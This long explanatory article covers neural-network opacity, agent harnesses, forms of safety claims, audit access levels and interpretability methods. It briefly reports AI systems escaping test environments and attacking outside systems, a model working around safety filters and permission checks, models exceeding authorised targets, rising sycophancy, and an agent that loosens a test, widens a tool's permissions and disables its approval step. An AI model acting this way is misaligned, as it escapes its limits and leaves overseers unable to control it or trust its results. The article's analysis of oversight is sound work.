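# Opacity in deployed AI systems, and whether analysis can show them safe

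## What a deployed AI system consists of, and what it would mean to show it safe

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday use, from chat assistants to driver-assistance software, contain neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from an automated training process rather than a programmer's design. Its makers can print all of these numbers and still be unable to explain why it produced a particular output. This lack of knowledge is usually called opacity, whether it arises because a company withholds access to the network or because nobody understands the parts that are visible. In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Ted Sumers of the AI company Anthropic compares making such a model to growing a plant rather than constructing a building.

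Opacity becomes a practical problem when people depend on a system and want to know whether it is safe. Judging whether analysis could settle that requires knowing what the system consists of and exactly what claim the analysis would have to support.

### How a network computes, and where its weights come from

A small network shows the principle. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes in five numbers describing an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The numbers pass through six intermediate layers of 45 units each. A unit multiplies every number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the result on if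 it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. In symbols, a layer that receives the list of numbers x computes

h = max(0, Wx + b)

where W holds the weights and b the constants. The last layer omits the cut-off at zero and produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: no alert, a weak or strong turn to the left, a weak or strong turn to the right.

Each of these networks has about 11,000 weights, counting the constants. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every encounter. The activations, which are the numbers h passed between layers, change with each input.

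A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the network performs badly at first. A formula called the loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process many times. The resulting network depends heavily on what the loss measures. Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a very large table of scores. With ordinary squared error as the loss, the network kept the table's turning advice in only 72–74% of the states that called for a turn. When they put a heavier penalty on errors that were liable to change the advice, the figure rose to 90–94%.

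Language models work the same way but are vastly larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights. Such a model takes in text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on information from others (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The model then predicts the next token. The surrounding software appends a token and runs the network again on the longer text.

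In pre-training, the program adjusts the weights to reduce errors in predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model continues text well but has no particular tendency to follow instructions or decline harmful ones. Developers instil these tendencies in post-training. They first train the model on example answers that people have written. They then collect human rankings of the model's own answers, fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training. For Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via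 Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pre-training stage and 45 billion for post-training.

Post-training has a large but uneven effect on behaviour. In the experiment that introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, the rate of unsupported statements in summaries and question-answering fell from 41% to 21%. InstructGPT also produced less toxic text than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Türkoğlu concludes that matching human preferences does not establish truthfulness or safety. Post-training can also introduce faults. In the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, preference training more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Post-training changes how often a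 model does things, but it does not produce a separate list of rules that an inspector could check, because the restraint is stored in the same weights as everything else.

### The model and the system around it

From here on, "model" means the trained network alone, with its weights fixed. The deployed system is the model together with everything around it in use: instructions, tools, filters, permissions and human procedures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have identical weights. Fable is open to anyone and has additional safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5's safeguards rerouted some high-risk requests to a weaker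 model, so the answer came from a different network than the one the user had selected.

Similarly, under the EU AI Act, models are components of AI systems and "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The boundary between model and system can be contentious. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts a case in which Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, answered privacy regulators by arguing that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces.

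The control algorithm is the procedure that turns inputs and model outputs into actions. In ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, it is mostly conventional code. The operational system relies on certified lookup tables (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*), and the neural version is a proposed replacement that uses far less memory. The neural version's control algorithm has one second to make each decision. It estimates the encounter from imperfect sensors, selects one of 45 small networks according to the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, runs that network, applies some preset penalties (against ending a strong turn too early, for instance) and issues the advice with the best score. The aircraft turns, the encounter changes, and the cycle repeats. A network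 that gives sensible advice in each state could still contribute to a collision over several cycles, which is why Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, insist on analysing the closed loop.

For a language model that acts through tools, an "agent", the control algorithm is called the harness. It can be very short. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven such programs, and the smallest has roughly 100 lines: a loop that sends the conversation to the model, executes the command that comes back, appends the result and continues until the task ends or a limit on cost or steps intervenes. Commercial harnesses do much more. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, list eight components:

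- planning
- memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- a sandbox (the technical boundary around what the agent's code can reach)
- permissions
- checks on outputs
- the machinery that handles retries and timeouts

Sandboxing and permissions should be treated separately because an agent inside a sound sandbox can still delete files there without authorisation.

It is easy to underestimate how much the harness matters. Gertler and colleagues report that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on a set of 50 programming tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records that GPT-6 Astra, at the same effort setting, scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another on a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. The harness can also affect safety results. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations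 and compromised outside systems. Using a test it developed afterwards, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and instructions, compared with its research set-up. This is the developer's own preliminary figure for a single test, but it is still a good reason to ask whether any safety result concerns the model or the system.

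### Two forms of safety claim

"This system is safe" is too vague to check. A checkable version usually takes one of two forms.

A universal claim has the form "for every input in set X, the output stays in set Y". Julian and colleagues give the example that a network will always alert if an intruder is nearby. Here X is the set of encounters within some stated distance and Y is every piece of advice except "no alert". *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) addresses a more ambitious claim about the whole control loop, that two aircraft will never collide, whatever their initial state. A single counterexample in X refutes a universal claim, however unlikely that input is in practice. The claim covers nothing outside X, and somebody has to define X and Y exactly, in what is called a specification. This is feasible for a collision-avoidance network, but nobody has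 a definition of Y for a chat assistant that captures "gives no harmful advice".

A probability claim has the form "under operating profile D, the probability of severe failure is at most p". The operating profile is the mix of inputs the system meets in use and how often each occurs. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million simulated encounters and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter with their final networks, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. Such claims tolerate some failures and require only a way to recognise a severe failure, not a complete description of good behaviour. Their weakness is that the result depends on D. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with lookup tables of their own, the networks agreed with the tables in 92% or more of the states that required no action but in only 57–70% of the states that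 required a manoeuvre. These tables use a finer grid than the 2018 one, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, the same networks would score well on average under a profile dominated by states that require no action, and poorly under a profile of close encounters.

A running example will make the numbers concrete. An assistant answers 100 million requests a day, and its operator wants fewer than one severe failure expected per year. Say that a severe failure is an answer or action that contributes to a death or to large, irreversible damage. The assistant handles 100 million × 365 = 36.5 billion requests a year, and the expected number of failures is that figure multiplied by the failure probability p. So the operator needs

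p < 1 / 36,500,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per request.

This goal is modest in one respect. If failures occur independently, a system exactly at the limit still has about a 63% chance of at least one severe failure in any given year. But showing by testing alone that a system meets the limit would take on the order of a hundred billion failure-free trials. Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Those incidents were not severe failures in the sense used here, and internal use is not public traffic, but the figure gives a sense of scale. A rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 incidents a day at 100 million requests, which is more than three million times the limit in the example.

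### What could count as evidence

Evidence for either form of claim comes from four main sources. Inspection means reading a network's weights and activations to look for an explanation of its behaviour. Proof means showing mathematically that a network or system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Testing means running the system on chosen or sampled inputs and counting the failures. The operating record is the system's history of successes and failures in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats all four as possible support for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

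People tend to judge a system mainly by how it has behaved so far. Those who have worked with an assistant for a year without trouble reasonably trust it more than they did on the first day. Test results can have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. That difference is real for the kind of task tested, but the results do not show what caused it. Training may have removed the tendency, or the tests may have lacked the circumstances that would bring it out. In a deployed system, a filter may also be catching the failures. Each of these would produce the same clean record today, but what happens when the circumstances or the filter change depends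 on which is true.

### Why the question changes once a system is in use

An operator who lacks evidence that a system is safe can hold it back before release. Once people have arranged their work around the system, withdrawing it does some harm too. The Chicago Booth article describes a growing dependence on tools whose reasoning their users cannot verify. After release, the operator has to decide whether to continue, restrict or alter the system, often before there is enough evidence to judge its safety.

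A system's uses also spread over time, and Anthropic notes that the risks of models change as they are "deployed in more and different contexts". In the running example, suppose that one request in a million starts to involve a new kind of task, and that the assistant fails severely in one out of 10,000 of those. The new task alone then contributes 10⁻¹⁰ to the failure probability, or between three and four severe failures a year, although 99.9999% of the traffic is the same as before.

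The system itself also keeps changing. Lee and colleagues observe that manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas the owner of an AI application often depends on a model that another company can update without notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes post-training in production as an ongoing process, in which developers of language models continually revise their preference data, safety policies and reward models. Harnesses change too. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of them with their versions from a quarter earlier and found that rules about behaviour had been moving from written instructions into configuration settings. Some agents can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first loosens a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally switches off the approval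 step that governed the tool. Each edit may look harmless on its own, but after the third the operator has a system with wider powers and weaker checks than the one they came to trust for its good record. Relying on that record for the changed system requires a separate argument that the changes made no difference to safety.

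## Why the inside of a deployed system resists inspection

To argue that a change did not make a system less safe, an operator needs to know how the system worked before and after the change. Outsiders usually cannot find out, because the developer keeps much of the system secret. Even the developer, who can see everything, cannot explain much of what the model does.

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, and most later writers use the same distinction. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret. Others are open to view, but most people lack the expertise to read code. Machine learning produces a third kind of opacity, which even experts cannot overcome, because a trained system does not break a problem into the steps a person would choose. In Burrell's example, a small network recognises handwritten digits, but its intermediate units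 do not correspond to the parts a person might look for, such as a closed loop or a horizontal bar.

An operator who lacks expertise can hire experts, but secrecy and the opacity of the network itself are harder to overcome. Removing the secrecy does not make the network less opaque, and making the network less opaque does not remove the secrecy.

### What developers withhold

Someone using a commercial assistant sees a text box and an answer, but usually not the standing instructions, filters, harness code, weights or training data. Models that reason at length before answering add another part that users can't see. When OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Updates can also go unannounced, so users may not know that the system they examined last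 month has changed.

Some of this secrecy protects the public. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its filters, and a published filter is easier to get around. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, so they think publishing more information cannot by itself justify trust in the most capable systems.

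The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chat assistants. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies out of 100. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The scores reflect what a company discloses rather than how good its model is, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out.

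The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then is hard to interpret because the index changed its criteria for the first time in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports this change along with Meta's drop from 60 to 31. The new criteria probably explain some of the decline, but at least some of it reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

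Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. An outsider who does not know what people use a system for cannot state the operating profile on which a probability claim about its safety depends. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result comes from the model having seen the questions before.

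Developers that publish a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while three others, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and read all its weights without learning what text it was trained on. The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about data, computing power and other inputs, perhaps because business buyers are in a better position to demand answers.

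Secrecy also affects what the public learns about failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but observes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that no independent institution would have found the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That may be slightly too strong in one case. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked, but OpenAI's records were needed to establish the cause.

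### What each level of access lets an assessor check

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the levels of access in the form researchers still use. They argued that an assessor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems that someone with the weights could find. They also stressed that full access to the model does not include access to the records of how the developer trained and deployed it, which they called "outside-the-box" access.

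| Access | What the assessor has | What the assessor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Whether the inputs tried lead to harmful, biased or false answers | Which part of the system produced an answer |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | How close the model came to giving an answer that it did not give | Most of the computation behind those probabilities |
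| White-box | Weights and activations, with the ability to run and retrain a copy | Whether a directed search finds inputs that cause failure; whether retraining brings back an unwanted ability | Training history and the rest of the deployed system |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal test results, staff | Whether test questions leaked into training; whether safeguards operate as the company describes | The model's internals, unless the assessor has white-box access too |

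Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, show why black-box testing is so limiting. Suppose Fable refuses a dangerous biology request. A black-box tester cannot tell whether the model itself declined or a filter blocked the request. If it was the filter, the refusal is no evidence about how Mythos would behave.

White-box access helps most with the search for failures. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights. An assessor who has the weights can compute gradients for the prompt instead, to find small changes that would make a harmful answer more likely. This is far more efficient than guessing at prompts. The assessor can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether an ability is gone or only hidden.

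Few assessors get full access to a deployed system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, match each type of auditor with the access it typically has. External researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have access between grey-box and white-box. Only the company's own teams routinely see everything. Users do have one advantage over those teams, because they encounter failures in everyday work that controlled tests missed.

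Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first of their four AI Assurance Levels matches the best current practice. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company's practices as a whole. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, so for now even a good audit relies partly on what the developer says.

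Secure hardware can reduce how much a developer and an outside evaluator need to trust each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Google did not want to hand over its weights, and AVERI did not want to reveal its test questions, since a developer who has seen the questions can train on them. The encrypted weights and questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed area of computer hardware that let both sides confirm that only code they had approved would run there. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. This method protects the test questions and makes a black-box test more trustworthy, but the evaluator still learns only what the model answered.

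Embedded assessment, as described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), goes further by having independent evaluators work inside a company, with access like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. There have been two such assessments so far. In March 2026, one staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Their access fell well short of an employee's because they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

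### Who can demand access

Most of this access depends on the developer's consent. Charnock and colleagues quote the published safety policies of three leading companies, whose wording leaves decisions about external evaluation to the company. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

The law has begun to provide for outside inspection. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The EU's code of practice for such models requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators evaluate their models. In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. Such an audit can show that a company follows its own published safety framework, but this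 doesn't show that the framework makes its systems safe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The value of these promises depends on terms that outsiders have not yet seen. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control, so that a company can remove sensitive information but not unflattering findings.

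Even an evaluator with the same access as OpenAI's or Anthropic's own researchers would be examining weights that those researchers cannot explain.

### Why the numbers have no fixed meaning

Humphreys opacity, named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys, depends on time as well as access. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) adopts a version in which a process is opaque if the responsible person cannot follow the steps from input to output quickly enough for it to be of use. By this standard, even the small collision-avoidance networks are opaque. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about three hours for 11,000 weights, but the aircraft needs a decision within one second. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, a single token would take more than 5,000 years.

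Even with time to work through all 11,000 multiplications, a person would learn that the network advised a left turn but would not find a reason that a pilot could recognise. Conventional flight software has lines such as "if the intruder is closer than this distance, raise an alert", but a network has no equivalent. In an older Scientific American article, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compared this to human memory, in which a phone number is stored across the strengths of many connections rather than in a single place in the brain.

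A single weight in a neural network cannot mean anything by itself. If you double all the incoming weights and the constant of one unit in a collision-avoidance network, and halve its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, because max(0, 2z) = 2 × max(0, z). An incoming weight of 0.8 could equally well have been 1.6. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the outputs either, so each layer of 45 units has about 10⁵⁶ equivalent orderings.

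An inspector can record which inputs activate an individual unit. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. Chicago Booth mentions neurons in language models that activate for topics as unrelated as legal contracts and medieval history. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The main explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French.

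### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show superposition in full. The input x is a list of features, each of which is zero most of the time. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller set of numbers h and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The model uses the same weights W to compress the input x and to reconstruct it as x′, and b is a set of constants. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on important features counting more.

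In one case, a network had five features to store and only two numbers to hold them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

Call the features A to E, going round the pentagon in steps of 72°. To read a feature, the network measures how far h extends in that feature's direction. If A alone is active with strength 1, reading A gives 1, as it should. Reading its neighbour B gives

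cos 72° ≈ 0.31

although B is absent. Reading C, which is 144° away, gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The next table shows all five readings for this case and for two cases in which a second feature is active as well.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

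The errors in the first row are easy to correct. The cut-off at zero removes the negative readings, and adding a constant of −0.31 removes the false readings at B and E. The constant also lowers A's reading to 0.69, but making the directions about 20% longer can offset this. Readings for weakly active features are still too low.

The result is much worse in the last row, where A and C are both active. There, h points exactly in the direction of B, and the two numbers are identical to those for B alone at a strength of 0.62. After applying the constant and the cut-off, the network reconstructs B, which is absent, and neither A nor C.

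Training can produce a model that mixes up features when they are active together, because this seldom happens. If each of five features is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the figure is about 0.1%. Making features ten times rarer makes these overlaps roughly a hundred times rarer, but reduces the benefit of storing an extra feature only tenfold. If features are rare enough, that benefit outweighs the harm from occasional mix-ups.

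Collisions between features can mislead a person inspecting the network. If B stands for something dangerous and an inspector sets an alarm on B's direction, the alarm goes off when A and C occur together, even without B. It may also stay silent when B occurs with D, because B's reading falls from 1 to 0.19. Looking at the two units separately is no better, since each responds to at least four of the five features. A collision on one input in a thousand barely affects the average loss, but that rate is far above the running example's limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per request. The collisions also fall on unusual combinations of features, which ordinary use is least likely to have covered.

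In a large model, each false reading is much smaller than 0.31, because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. But the inspector of the pentagon knew how many features there were, what they stood for and where they pointed. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and it is not certain that everything a model computes takes the form of features with fixed directions.

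### Several explanations for the same network

Suppose that an inspector does arrive at an explanation that fits. It may not be the only one. A network with two hidden units illustrates the problem:

f(a, b) = max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

If a and b are each 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One inspector could describe this as logic, in which the first unit detects that at least one input is on, the second detects that both are, and the output is "at least one but not both". Another could describe it as arithmetic, in which the first unit counts the inputs that are on, the second corrects for a count of two, and the output indicates whether the count is odd.

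Both descriptions are right for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but they disagree on an input that neither inspector tried. When a and b are both 0.5, the sum is 1 and the network outputs 1, as the counting description predicts. Under the logical description, the output should be 0 if any value above zero counts as "on". In a network this small, an inspector can find out which description is right by changing a unit's value and watching the output.

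Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the standard interpretability methods generally lead to a single explanation of a network's behaviour. Researchers mostly use one of two approaches. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what it does. Others start with a possible algorithm and look for places in the network that behave like its steps, including when an experimenter alters their values. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Neither approach led to a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and different algorithms matched the same network even when its internal values were altered.

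Statisticians face the same problem in factor analysis, which explains observed data by a few hidden variables. Veronika Ročková, a statistician at Chicago Booth, notes that rotating the solution gives "infinitely many equivalent solutions" with exactly the same fit, and she suggests picking a simple one. That is sensible when the aim is a readable summary of the data. It is a weaker way to establish how a network works, because training did not push the network towards the simplest of the mechanisms that fit.

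Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. That seems right for many purposes. An engineer fixing a known fault can use any explanation that leads to a working fix. But supporting a claim about all cases requires more, because two explanations that agree on every case examined so far can disagree on the next one, and only one of them might predict a failure there.

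### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding even one good circuit can be very hard. The collision-avoidance network has 270 units in its intermediate layers, and any subset of them could be a circuit, which gives 2²⁷⁰ (about 2 × 10⁸¹) candidates. That is too many to try one by one, so the search is feasible only if there is a faster method.

Many questions about the circuits inside a neural network probably have no fast general method of solution. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many such questions for simple layered networks, such as how to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input. They proved that many of these questions are NP-hard or worse. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the required time growing impractically fast as the problem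 gets larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many of the questions remained hard when Adolfi and colleagues restricted features of the network or the circuit, and some remained hard when they asked only for an approximate answer.

A circuit that explains the network's behaviour on every input is even harder to find than one for a single input, because just checking a proposed circuit involves all the inputs. Yet only a circuit that covers every input would support a universal safety claim.

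These results concern the worst case. Some methods may still work well on particular networks, and training may produce networks that are easier to analyze than the worst. Adolfi and colleagues also found less ambitious problems that a computer can solve efficiently, such as finding a circuit that contains at least one component known to be indispensable, even if other components in it are unnecessary. Researchers can therefore often get something useful with a reasonable amount of computation. But if NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient procedure can find the smallest complete explanation of every network.

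### Whether understanding will fall further behind

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in *Science* in June 2026 that people may soon understand AI systems less well than they do now. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* sets out their reasons. AI systems increasingly help to design and refine other AI systems, so results may improve while people know less about what produces them, which Horvitz and West call operational opacity. What they call interactional opacity may arise when AI agents communicate mostly with one another, because their messages could drift so far from ordinary language that the agents can still interpret them but people cannot. They also worry that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

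This is a forecast, and neither trend has a measure comparable to the transparency index. The investigation at OpenAI gives an idea of what that future could look like. According to Charnock and colleagues, the incident was so large that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators had records of what the agents had done, but too many for a small team to read in six days. Horvitz and West think partial understanding is valuable if it catches risks early, and they do not call for complete understanding. They want systems that take part in their own development to produce explanations that people can examine.

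In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that developers should design models that are interpretable from the outset. She rejects the premise that people must accept black boxes and then try to explain them. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A handful of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

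Rudin argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, as they do for many real problems, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Statisticians call this collection of models the Rashomon set. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports her 2026 keynote, in which she argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her algorithms already help to predict seizures, according to AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026).

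The argument is strongest where the inputs already mean something to people, as age and previous offences do. The inputs to a language model are tokens, and nobody has found a short list of rules that writes working software or answers questions about contracts. Bryon Aragam of Chicago Booth is more optimistic, and says developers can build the largest and deepest network they like and "still have interpretability baked in from the beginning". He helped develop a method that adds a penalty during training whenever the relationships the model learns form a loop, so that fire can predict the alarm or the alarm can predict fire, but not both. He and his colleagues can also add a small module to an existing model, with a few settings that correspond to ideas people recognise. This is more practical for a system already in use because it avoids months or years of retraining. But a setting that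 reliably controls one concept does not explain the rest of what the model computes.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they isolated circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts. Setting more weights to zero made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020.

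## What reading a network's internals can and cannot establish

Few models in use have weights sparse enough to read directly, so interpretability researchers mostly use tools that they apply after training. Nearly all of these tools start from a copy of the residual stream, a long list of numbers that a language model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it, and a researcher with white-box access can copy it at any layer. The copy, written h below, has thousands of entries in a large model.

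### Linear probes

A linear probe checks whether h contains information about one chosen property, such as whether a user intends harm. The researcher collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records h each time. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds weights w and a constant c for which

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

is close to 1 on the harmful prompts and close to 0 on the harmless ones. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the entries of h. From then on, the probe turns any new h into an estimated probability of harm. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model has to compute h anyway.

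A designer can build a probe only for something they have thought of and can find examples of. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, so if the harmful prompts are ruder than the harmless ones, it may detect rudeness instead of harm. Even a probe that works well shows only that the information is present in the network's activations, and the model may never act on it.

Even a very accurate probe raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare. In the running example of 100 million daily requests, suppose that one in a million is harmful, and that a probe catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 99 harmful requests a day and flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. An operator could still use the probe to choose which conversations get a slower and more expensive check.

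### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list a model's features without naming them in advance, by undoing the superposition that packs many features into few units. It is a second network, trained on a very large number of recordings of h. It converts each recording into a list f of feature strengths, usually much longer than h itself, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

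f = max(0, Eh + b)

h′ = Df + b′

E and D hold the autoencoder's weights, and b and b′ are constants. Training minimises

‖h − h′‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. After training, a person or another language model looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "legal contracts".

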